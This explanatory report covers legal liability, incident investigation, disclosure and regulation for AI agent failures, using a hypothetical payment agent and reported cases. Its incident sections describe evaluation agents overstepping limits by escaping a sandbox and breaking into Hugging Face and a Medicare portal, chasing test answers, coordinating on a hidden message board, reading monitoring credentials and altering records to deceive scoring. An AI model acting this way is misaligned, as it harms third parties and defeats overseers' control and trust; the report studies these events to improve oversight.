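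The invented firm's payments are commercial transfers, which fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If the bank and its customer agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it. The faulty payments all carried a valid credential, so the bank probably owes no refund. According to Goodwin, a customer who hands over credentials remains responsible until it tells the bank it has revoked them. The firm should therefore notify the bank as soon as it begins shutting down the agent, and record the time.

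### Statutory rules on automated errors

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 applies in every US state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two automated programs can form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing. A party therefore can't escape a contract merely because no human reviewed it.

Section 10 covers changes and errors in messages between the parties. The official comment gives the example of a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose system changes the order to 1,000. If the parties agreed on a security procedure for detecting such errors and only one followed it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. Consumer Reports' *Empowering Consumers with Personal AI Agents* suggests that a consumer and a retailer could agree on a spending limit for the consumer's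 agent. If the retailer then failed to apply the limit, a consumer who had followed the procedure could presumably cancel an order above the limit.

The section also protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's automated program, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. They can avoid the order if the program gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. To do so, they must promptly notify the other side, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The parties can't exclude this protection by contract.

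Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes the provision as letting customers reverse a transaction if their shopping agent gave them no way to prevent or correct an error. That reading seems too broad, because the official comment limits the provision to human error and treats a program's own error as a system error. Unless the parties have agreed on a security procedure, system errors fall under the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. A customer who typed the wrong date might therefore have a remedy under section 10, but a customer whose agent misread a correct date would not.

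The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting deals more directly with AI agents. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, published it with a guide for legislators. It binds nobody until a country enacts it, and the article on unexpected actions is optional even then. The article starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system does. It then makes an exception. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

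- the business could not reasonably have expected the action; and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it.

The parties can agree otherwise, and the guide mentions trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous trades. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms that build on the Model Law, though the European Law Institute had not approved the May draft.

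Companies that use AI agents could find the first condition difficult to meet. Agents are known to make mistakes, and suppliers' contracts often warn of this. If a court asks whether the company could have expected some error, the company will nearly always fail the condition, and the exception will protect almost nobody. The company has a much better case if the court asks whether it could have expected the particular action, such as paying ten times the price. Under the guide, courts should consider the circumstances of the particular action at the time, which favours the narrower question. But the guide also lists information about the system's design and operation as potentially relevant, so a specific warning about decimal errors could count against the company.

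### Quoine v B2C2

Where no statute applies, courts use the general law of mistake, which judges developed for people who negotiate with each other. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied it to contracts made by two computer programs.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and its own program made about 98% of the trades that kept the market supplied with offers. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days, offers on the exchange ran low. On 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed the cryptocurrency ether might be unable to repay it, so the software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

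The seller was B2C2, a trading company whose software ran with little human involvement. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for use when there was too little market data. The two programs made 13 trades at or just below that price, about 250 times the market rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received some 3,093 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12.

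Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and reversed the entries in the customers' accounts. This was technically easy because Quoine kept the accounts, but B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible". A risk statement on its website warned that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts found nothing in the contract that allowed it to.

Quoine also argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers were mistaken about the price. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known and acted unconscionably. But neither party knew about these trades until after they happened.

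B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its response to an empty market reflected a choice its programmer, Boonen, had made earlier. Four of the five judges therefore asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and had set out to exploit this. They accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also held that the customers' mistake concerned how the exchange would work, not a term of the contract. The trades were therefore valid, and Quoine had broken its contract by cancelling them.

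Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Such a trader would plainly have thought something had gone wrong, as Boonen did when he emailed Quoine at 6.15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have allowed the trades to be set aside. The remedy would have been discretionary, so a court could refuse it if B2C2's software had already resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer. The majority thought this approach artificial. Both sides had chosen to trade by computer without keeping a right to review the result, and the majority saw no basis for a court to add one afterwards.

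B2C2's victory didn't fully restore its position either. The judge refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much by the time of the trial that doing so would have caused hardship, and left damages for a later hearing.

### Testing the two approaches on AI agents

The majority's test depends on someone having chosen the program's response in advance. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to buy stock as cheaply as possible, and the agent finds a seller whose listed prices are missing a digit. The model developer trained the model for general use, the system provider wrote broad instructions, and the company set a goal. None of them decided how the agent should respond to a missing digit. A court that asked what they had in mind would almost always find that nobody knew of the mistake, so the seller would be bound.

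The majority's reasoning does carry over in one respect, because they counted anything that the programmer or the person running the software learned before the contract was made. A company that discovers its agent is buying from a broken price list and leaves it running therefore has the necessary knowledge. The majority confined their analysis to deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop further for a computer with "a mind of its own". When drafting its Model Law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a party's state of mind in automated dealings, but left the matter to judges.

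Mance's test can be applied without a programmer because it depends on the transaction and its circumstances. It would cover a price 250 times too high, whatever software produced it. Stanford Law School raises the case of an agent that books a hotel in France and leaves a note that the guest is coming for a conference in Paris, Texas. Any receptionist who read the note would see the mistake. On Mance's approach, the hotel couldn't avoid that conclusion by having software file the note unread.

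The test is less helpful with smaller errors. In an earlier trial of the vending machine at Anthropic's office, the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost. A reasonable customer might have thought the low price was a promotion. Agents can also resell goods within seconds, so an innocent buyer may own them before any person has looked at the first sale.

AI agents may also produce evidence that B2C2's software did not. An agent might write in its log that a price looks like a mistake and then make the purchase. Neither judgment settles whether a court should treat that note as the company's own knowledge. Mance's test would make the question less important, which is one reason it seems the better starting point for large and obvious errors. But the test comes from a dissent, so a company can't count on a court adopting it.

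### Recovering the overpayments

The invented firm's clients are in a stronger legal position than Quoine's customers were. To recover money for unjust enrichment in Singapore, a claimant must show that the other side gained, that the gain was at the claimant's expense, and that it was unjust. Quoine's argument failed because valid contracts entitled B2C2 to the bitcoin. The suppliers' contracts entitle them to $500 on average, not $5,000, so they have no contractual right to keep the rest. But many common-law countries protect a recipient who in good faith spent the money in a way they otherwise wouldn't have. The supplier that bought materials with what it thought was an advance might rely on that protection.

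If the suppliers return four-fifths of the $2.25 million, the client recovers $1.8 million and loses $450,000, because some suppliers are insolvent, have a defence or can't be found. Some of the $1.8 million might come as credit against future invoices. A supplier that owes $4,500 and bills $500 at a time would take nine invoices to repay it, and the client would lose any remaining credit if the supplier failed first.

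Whether to pursue the remaining suppliers depends on the amounts. A claim that costs $1,500 and succeeds half the time is worth bringing for an excess of $4,500, since it returns $2,250 on average, but not for the $450 excess on a $50 invoice.

The clients bear the loss until the money is returned, because it left their accounts and the bank probably owes them nothing. If the firm has 50 clients and the errors are spread evenly, each is $45,000 short on the first morning, and some may be unable to pay wages. The interest is minor by comparison. If the repayments arrive steadily over 60 days, the average shortfall is $1.35 million, and the interest on it at 8% a year is about $18,000.

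The firm could replace the clients' money immediately and pursue the suppliers itself. Its contracts with the clients should state whether it must, because a court could take years to decide who was careless. But the firm would need $2.25 million on the first day, five times what it would eventually lose, and few bookkeeping firms have that much available. With the $60,000 hourly cap described earlier, it would need only $54,000 and would lose $10,800 at the same recovery rate.

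## Establishing what happened and telling those affected

The hypothetical firm has to tell its clients on the first morning that their money is missing, probably before it knows why. It also has to find the cause, because the agent could repeat the payments after a restart and because the cause affects who pays for the loss. If the firm repairs the agent hastily, it can destroy the evidence it needs to find the cause.

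### Preserving the evidence

Before any repairs begin, the firm should copy the records to a place where neither the agent nor the people repairing it can change them. Besides the logs, it needs the exact version of everything that shaped the agent's behaviour, including the model, the harness, the instructions and the invoice templates. The model's product name is not enough, since a developer may update a hosted model without renaming it. The firm should also copy its record of permissions and note when staff withdrew each credential, but leave the secret keys out of the file.

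The bank, the system provider and the model developer hold other evidence and may delete old logs automatically. The firm should ask them on the first day to keep everything from the night of the fault. Authorities may also ask for evidence to be kept. After the Hugging Face intrusion described below, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena and other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

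### Finding where the error began

The firm can take one $500 invoice and follow the amount through the records until it becomes $5,000.

| First record that shows $5,000 | Where the error probably entered | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice or purchase order | The task: the agent received wrong information | The client and the supplier |
| The text the model received | The deployment: the firm's template or settings | The firm |
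| The amount the model returned | The model | The system provider, with the model developer |
| The request the harness sent | The system: the provider's own code | The system provider |
| The bank's record | The system: the connection to the bank | The tooling provider and the bank |

This shows where the error entered but not why nothing caught it. If the model misread a decimal point, the error still went uncaught because the provider left out a check against the purchase order and the firm set no cap. Causes can also combine. For example, the model might misread amounts only when the template leaves out the currency. To test for this, the investigators can run the invoice through the model with the old template and then with a corrected one, changing nothing else.

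### When the agent does not repeat the error

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a different result. The websites and databases that an agent uses also change. A successful rerun therefore proves little. The firm can still establish what the agent did, because the logs and the bank's records show which payments went out. It remains uncertain why the agent acted as it did and how often it would do so again.

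To estimate this, investigators can replay the saved input to the model many times, using a simulated bank so that no money moves. The tenfold fault affected every payment, so a few replays should reproduce it if the cause lies in the template or the model. Rare errors are harder to reproduce. If a different fault affected one payment in 1,000, or two a day, the chance that 100 replays would all succeed is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, so their success would be very weak evidence that the fault was absent. The firm would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Even then, it would miss an error that depends on something the simulation leaves out, such as a slow bank connection at night.

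Searching old records for similar cases is also unreliable. Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts of its models' tests and found three cases in which a model had attacked real systems. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the search missed a fourth, which Anthropic found only while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. A list of every test with internet access, compiled without AI, might have exposed the gap.

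AI tools may also fail when investigators need them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the July intrusion with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved malicious code. It then used the open-weight model GLM, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). A company that plans to investigate with AI should test beforehand whether its chosen model will analyse malicious code.

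### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test they were taking, which measured how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards, in an environment meant to have no internet access. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Nobody had told the agents to do this. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the break-in.

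Staff at OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who later handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | An alert led on-call staff to an evaluation whose agents were probing the internal network | They advised that the run did not need to stop |
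| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator-level control of a shared internal service | Staff opened a security incident, saved the evidence, withdrew credentials and rebuilt the service. Evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced the day before that an AI agent system had broken in | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
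| July 19 | A new alert showed unusual activity on the internal service | Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later |

Nobody at OpenAI noticed what the agents were doing outside the company between July 7 and July 17. The agents regained internet access on July 8, entered an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal on July 9, and found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10. They were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13.

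The team that made the late-May observation did not share it with others. OpenAI has not explained why, and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs. On June 27, however, the responders correctly traced the activity to an evaluation and knew about the message board, so lack of information was not the main problem. They may have thought that odd behaviour in a security test was harmless as long as it stayed inside the company.

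On July 5, staff treated the incident as a break-in. They closed the route the agents had used to get out, but nobody with the authority to delay the restart seems to have asked why the agents had used it and whether they would try another. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not yet understand the wider implications. Before a restart, someone should have to explain the agents' behaviour as well as confirm the repair.

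The delay on July 19 also gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems while responders were investigating. The secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. On July 20, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's internal service in the attack. Until July 20, OpenAI had the agents' records but didn't know about the damage, which Hugging Face had found without identifying its source. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

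OpenAI had a system that monitored agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the current version of the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That may be right, although OpenAI improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident. Even an earlier alert would have achieved little if staff had again let the run continue.

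A new rule addresses that weakness. After the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But the time limit has to suit the agent. For the invented payment agent, 30 minutes of the fault would cost $187,500.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore left out the late-May observation, the June 27 decision and the response on July 19. These three matter more for judging OpenAI's supervision than what the agents did once they were out.

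The incident also had causes in all four places listed earlier. Training had sometimes rewarded the model for probing its surroundings. The system gave separate agents a shared service they could communicate through. OpenAI had deployed them without its usual safeguards or monitor. And the task included 198 problems, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved problem was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there.

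OpenAI later ran a model through this evaluation with the harness and instructions of a public product. In preliminary experiments, its rate of attacks on infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The setup evidently had a large effect, but the model had still learned the behaviour in training.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. In this case, most of the agents already had the answer to their problem, yet some kept attacking Hugging Face for days. A log of actions could not show why, but their reasoning and messages show that they expected the scoring program to reject an answer without proof that they had found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for such proof, so the agents gained nothing by continuing.

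An agent's reasoning can also rule out the explanation that it simply failed to recognise that it might be exceeding its permission. One agent wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then mentioned its goal. For agents like this, adding a reminder to their instructions might not have been enough.

But the model generates its own chain of thought and may leave out something that influenced the action. A model penalised in training for writing about cheating may learn to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to deceive the automated scoring. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use, and it found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers, although successful attempts would be the hardest to observe.

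Reasoning that an agent writes before acting is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, such as the "confession" at PocketOS. Investigators can also test it. Suppose the payment agent writes that it skipped a check because the client had marked an invoice urgent. Investigators can replay the case many times with and without that mark, and if the agent skips the check equally often, the stated reason probably wasn't the cause. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious shows very little either way.

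A deployer may see only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the invented firm's contract should require the system provider to obtain and keep the full text where the model developer makes it available. How far a court would accept any of this as proof of fault is a separate question.

### Telling those affected

The hypothetical firm should first call the bank, which may still be able to hold some payments, and then the clients, who are each $45,000 short. It should call the suppliers next, before they spend the money. The first message should state what happened, which payments it affects, what the recipient should do, what the firm doesn't yet know and when the firm will write again. It should not name a cause the firm has only guessed at.

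Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a reasonable example of an early notice. The company published it on July 16, three days after the intrusion ended. In it, the company listed what the intruder had accessed, said it was still assessing whether customer data was affected, and promised to contact anyone affected.

The breach of an Australian government website shows how notification can go wrong. An internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, it broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

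OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of old test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI described a "security vulnerability" and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. Agency staff found the email about 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

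That office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, then knew about it for at least another 29 before telling the agency. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. Better monitoring would have shortened the first period, but to shorten the second, OpenAI only had to decide to tell the agency sooner.

The choice of inbox made things worse. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* invites people to report weaknesses in the agency's systems and excludes unlawful activity. OpenAI may not have used that channel, but staff who sort tip-offs about possible flaws have little reason to expect news of an intrusion that has already happened. A company in OpenAI's position should contact a named security officer, state in the first line that its agent entered the system, and keep trying until someone replies.

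Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, Australian time, and said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

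The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet then reviewed the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticises the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure how new this kind of incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

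Some of those affected by OpenAI's agents first heard about it from people outside the company. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, Nolan (2026) reports that independent researchers traced agents that appeared to be OpenAI's to at least 12 more websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing the most severe cases first and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Starting with the most severe cases makes sense, but the owner of a small website can't remove what an agent left there until they know about it.

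Existing notification laws mostly concern personal data. The EU's data protection regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the authority about a personal data breach that could put people at risk. Australian law allows 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that a 2023 internal audit found Services Australia was missing that limit. These laws probably wouldn't cover the Medicare breach if the agent reached no personal information. They wouldn't normally cover the invented firm's overpayments either, so its duty to tell clients would come mainly from its contracts and any professional rules.

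### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident occurred. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
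- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident involves critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities.

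Many agents fall outside these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk systems, and the Act does not list paying invoices as a high-risk use. The invented firm's provider would therefore probably not have to report even a $2.25 million loss under Article 73. The obligations for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the article will have little practical effect before then.

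The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the possibility that European reporting rules don't cover the internal model that did most of the work, because OpenAI never put it on the market.

Where Article 73 does apply, the causal link can be hard to prove. Suppose an agent screens job applications, which the Act treats as high-risk, and an employer rejects an unusual number of older applicants. The provider has the agent's scores, while the employer knows whom it rejected and why. A recruiter made each final decision and might have rejected some of them anyway. One case proves almost nothing, so someone has to combine both sets of records and compare many similar applicants. If the agent no longer gives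 the same scores, replaying the applications can give only an estimate.

The "reasonable likelihood" standard helps because the provider can report before it finishes this work, but it still has to connect the harm with its own system. Hugging Face and OpenAI had each been investigating, but could not make that connection until they compared credentials. A provider should therefore ask who might have been harmed as soon as it finds that an agent has left its permitted area, and contact them before it has proof.

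The 15-day limit also depends on when the provider becomes aware of the incident. If a similar limit had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report by August 27 at the latest, two weeks before it sent the email. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before that. On its own, it favours a company that doesn't look for incidents, which is why the Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them in use.

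Australia has not yet set its own reporting deadline. PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour that harms nobody. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but this created no reporting duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that the government plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks, with legislation expected in 2027.

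## What regulators can demand or order

A regulator that learns of an incident may be able to obtain information, inspect the company, require changes, or order a halt or withdrawal. It can have one of these powers without the others. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, can compel an AI company to produce documents, but it can't order a model taken offline without going to court or completing a lengthy proceeding of its own.

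No regulator could have prevented the hypothetical clients' losses on the night of the fault, because the overpayments ran at $375,000 an hour and no authority would have learned of them before morning. Regulators can do more about an agent that keeps failing, or about a provider that has sold the same faulty agent to hundreds of firms. The speeds in this table are estimates based on the procedures each authority must follow.

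| Power | European Union | United States | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | National authorities and the AI Office, from the companies each supervises | The FTC and state attorneys general, from companies they investigate | Weeks, or months if the company goes to court |
| Inspect | The same authorities, on site or remotely | No general power over AI developers | Days to weeks, since some visits need a judge's permission |
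| Require changes | The same authorities, after hearing the company | The FTC and attorneys general, by settlement or through the courts | Months, sometimes years |
| Halt or withdraw | The same authorities for AI systems, the European Commission for general-purpose models | No general power, but export controls or a court injunction in some cases | Days in an emergency, otherwise weeks to months |

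### Who supervises which agent in the EU

Two kinds of authority enforce the EU AI Act. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe and lawful, supervise AI systems. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind most agents. An agent is a system built on a model, so both authorities may supervise it.

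The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to give the AI Office exclusive competence over systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model. The Office also supervises AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Even when one company built both the system and the model, national authorities remain responsible for several areas, including critical infrastructure, border control, the administration of justice and certain systems of financial institutions. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and the AI Office's new powers began to apply on August 2, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

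OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent therefore seems to fall to the AI Office, because OpenAI built both the model and the agent. HubSpot's Breeze runs on OpenAI's models, so a national authority would supervise the agent and the AI Office would supervise the model. It is less clear who is in charge when a provider lets customers choose between its own model and a competitor's, because the answer might depend on the customer's choice.

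The AI Office has exclusive competence over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. Suppose the invented firm bought its agent from a company that also trained the model. The AI Office would supervise that company and a national authority would supervise the firm, so each would start with only part of the records.

A national authority that suspects a provider under the AI Office's supervision must send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must say without undue delay, and within four months at most, whether it will use its powers. An agent as busy as the payment agent would make about 240,000 payments in four months. The AI Office can also act on its own initiative, but the amendments set no shorter deadline for urgent cases.

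### How an EU investigation becomes an order

The AI Office can ask for information by simple request or by formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. A formal decision makes the answer compulsory, and the company can be fined for an incomplete one. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and to explain how its system works. It should probably issue the order to keep data first, before old logs are deleted. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, authorities can demand full access to documentation and datasets, and under certain conditions to source code.

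During an inspection, officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive but cannot question whether the inspection is needed. These powers of entry cover premises in the EU, so if a developer keeps its engineers and servers in California, a remote inspection is likely to be more useful than a visit to its Dublin office.

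To require changes, the AI Office first sends the company its preliminary findings. It then issues a decision with a reasonable deadline, or accepts commitments from the company and makes them binding. A company that doesn't comply faces fines and a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, the daily penalty could be up to €500,000. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase these penalties.

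Both kinds of authority can restrict an AI system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office must first notify the national authority of each market affected. EU market surveillance law normally gives the company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority issues an order, except in urgent cases. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a company told to correct or withdraw a risky system then has at most 15 more working days to comply. The ordinary process can therefore take five weeks.

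For models, by contrast, Article 93 of the AI Act says the European Commission may "request" that a developer reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer beforehand, and the Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Commission can choose whether to intervene at all, whereas the Act expressly requires the authorities to respond to a serious incident involving a high-risk system.

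If a provider won't cooperate, an authority can ask other companies to restrict access to the interface customers use to reach the system. That could matter for an agent whose provider has no office in Europe.

For now, these authorities have little to enforce against most agents, because the duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect and many agents fall outside them anyway.

### Inspecting an agent that works continuously

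An agent's behaviour can change after an inspection because the provider updates the model, the deployer adds a tool, or a website the agent depends on changes. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the Act for relying largely on reports made before a system reaches the market. Such a report can be accurate when the company files it but still omit behaviour that later causes harm.

The hypothetical agent makes 730,000 payments a year. If it has one six-hour fault in a year, an inspector who watches it on one randomly chosen day that year has about a 0.3% chance of being there on the day it happens. Reading the year's logs would reveal the fault, but long after the money had gone.

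An occasional inspection is better suited to testing the controls. The inspector could ask the firm to attempt a payment above the agent's cap in a test system, phone the person who is supposed to answer alerts at 2 a.m., and watch the firm rehearse stopping the agent. These checks give some indication of how the controls will work in the coming months, even if the agent's behaviour changes. But they too become outdated if someone raises the cap or gives the agent a new credential.

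Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer regulators to have ongoing visibility into how agents behave. For example, a regulator could require automatic notice whenever a high-risk agent changes its model or hits a safety limit. Regulators would need staff to read these notices, and the AI Office had only 125 people in late 2025, including economists and policy analysts. Its senior technical staff earned between $52,000 and $109,000, while the UK's AI Security Institute paid $126,000 to $175,000 for such roles and the independent evaluator METR paid its research engineers $200,000 to $340,000. The amendments require the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, and allow the office to appoint outside experts and recover its costs from companies that break the rules. These provisions help more with funding than with hiring people who understand agents.

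### What US authorities can do now

The United States has no federal law that specifically regulates AI agents. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the technology as subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes. For investigations, the most important of these is the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces.

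CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

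The FTC can obtain changes through a settlement, a court order or its own administrative proceedings. A 2023 settlement barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had bought the technology from others, so the FTC can act against companies that deploy a system as well as those that develop it. The settlement came more than three years after Rite Aid said it had stopped using the system, which suggests that this process can be slow.

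State attorneys general have similar powers under their states' consumer protection laws. They can demand documents, as Alabama's did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they can ask a court for an injunction. Fifty states can investigate the same incident at once, which makes it harder for a company to rely on one regulator's reluctance to act, although the company may have to answer the same question many times.

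The federal government has already caused two AI models to be taken offline, apparently without intending to. In June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to find and exploit security flaws. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Roll Call quotes the company as saying it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The department lifted the controls later that month.

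This halt was fast and effective, at least for models that Anthropic served from its own computers. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreign buyers, and a regulator that uses them on a malfunctioning agent can't easily target one customer or one dangerous function. In this case, American businesses also lost access because of a rule meant for foreign buyers.

### The White House Accord and outside evaluators

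The United States has voluntary commitments rather than a general power to inspect. The main ones are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.) Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

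A company that misses the December date breaks its promise, but the Accord itself does not make that illegal. The FTC might be able to treat a public promise as deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, though enforcing the Accord this way would be indirect and slow.

Some evaluators already work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The groups publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

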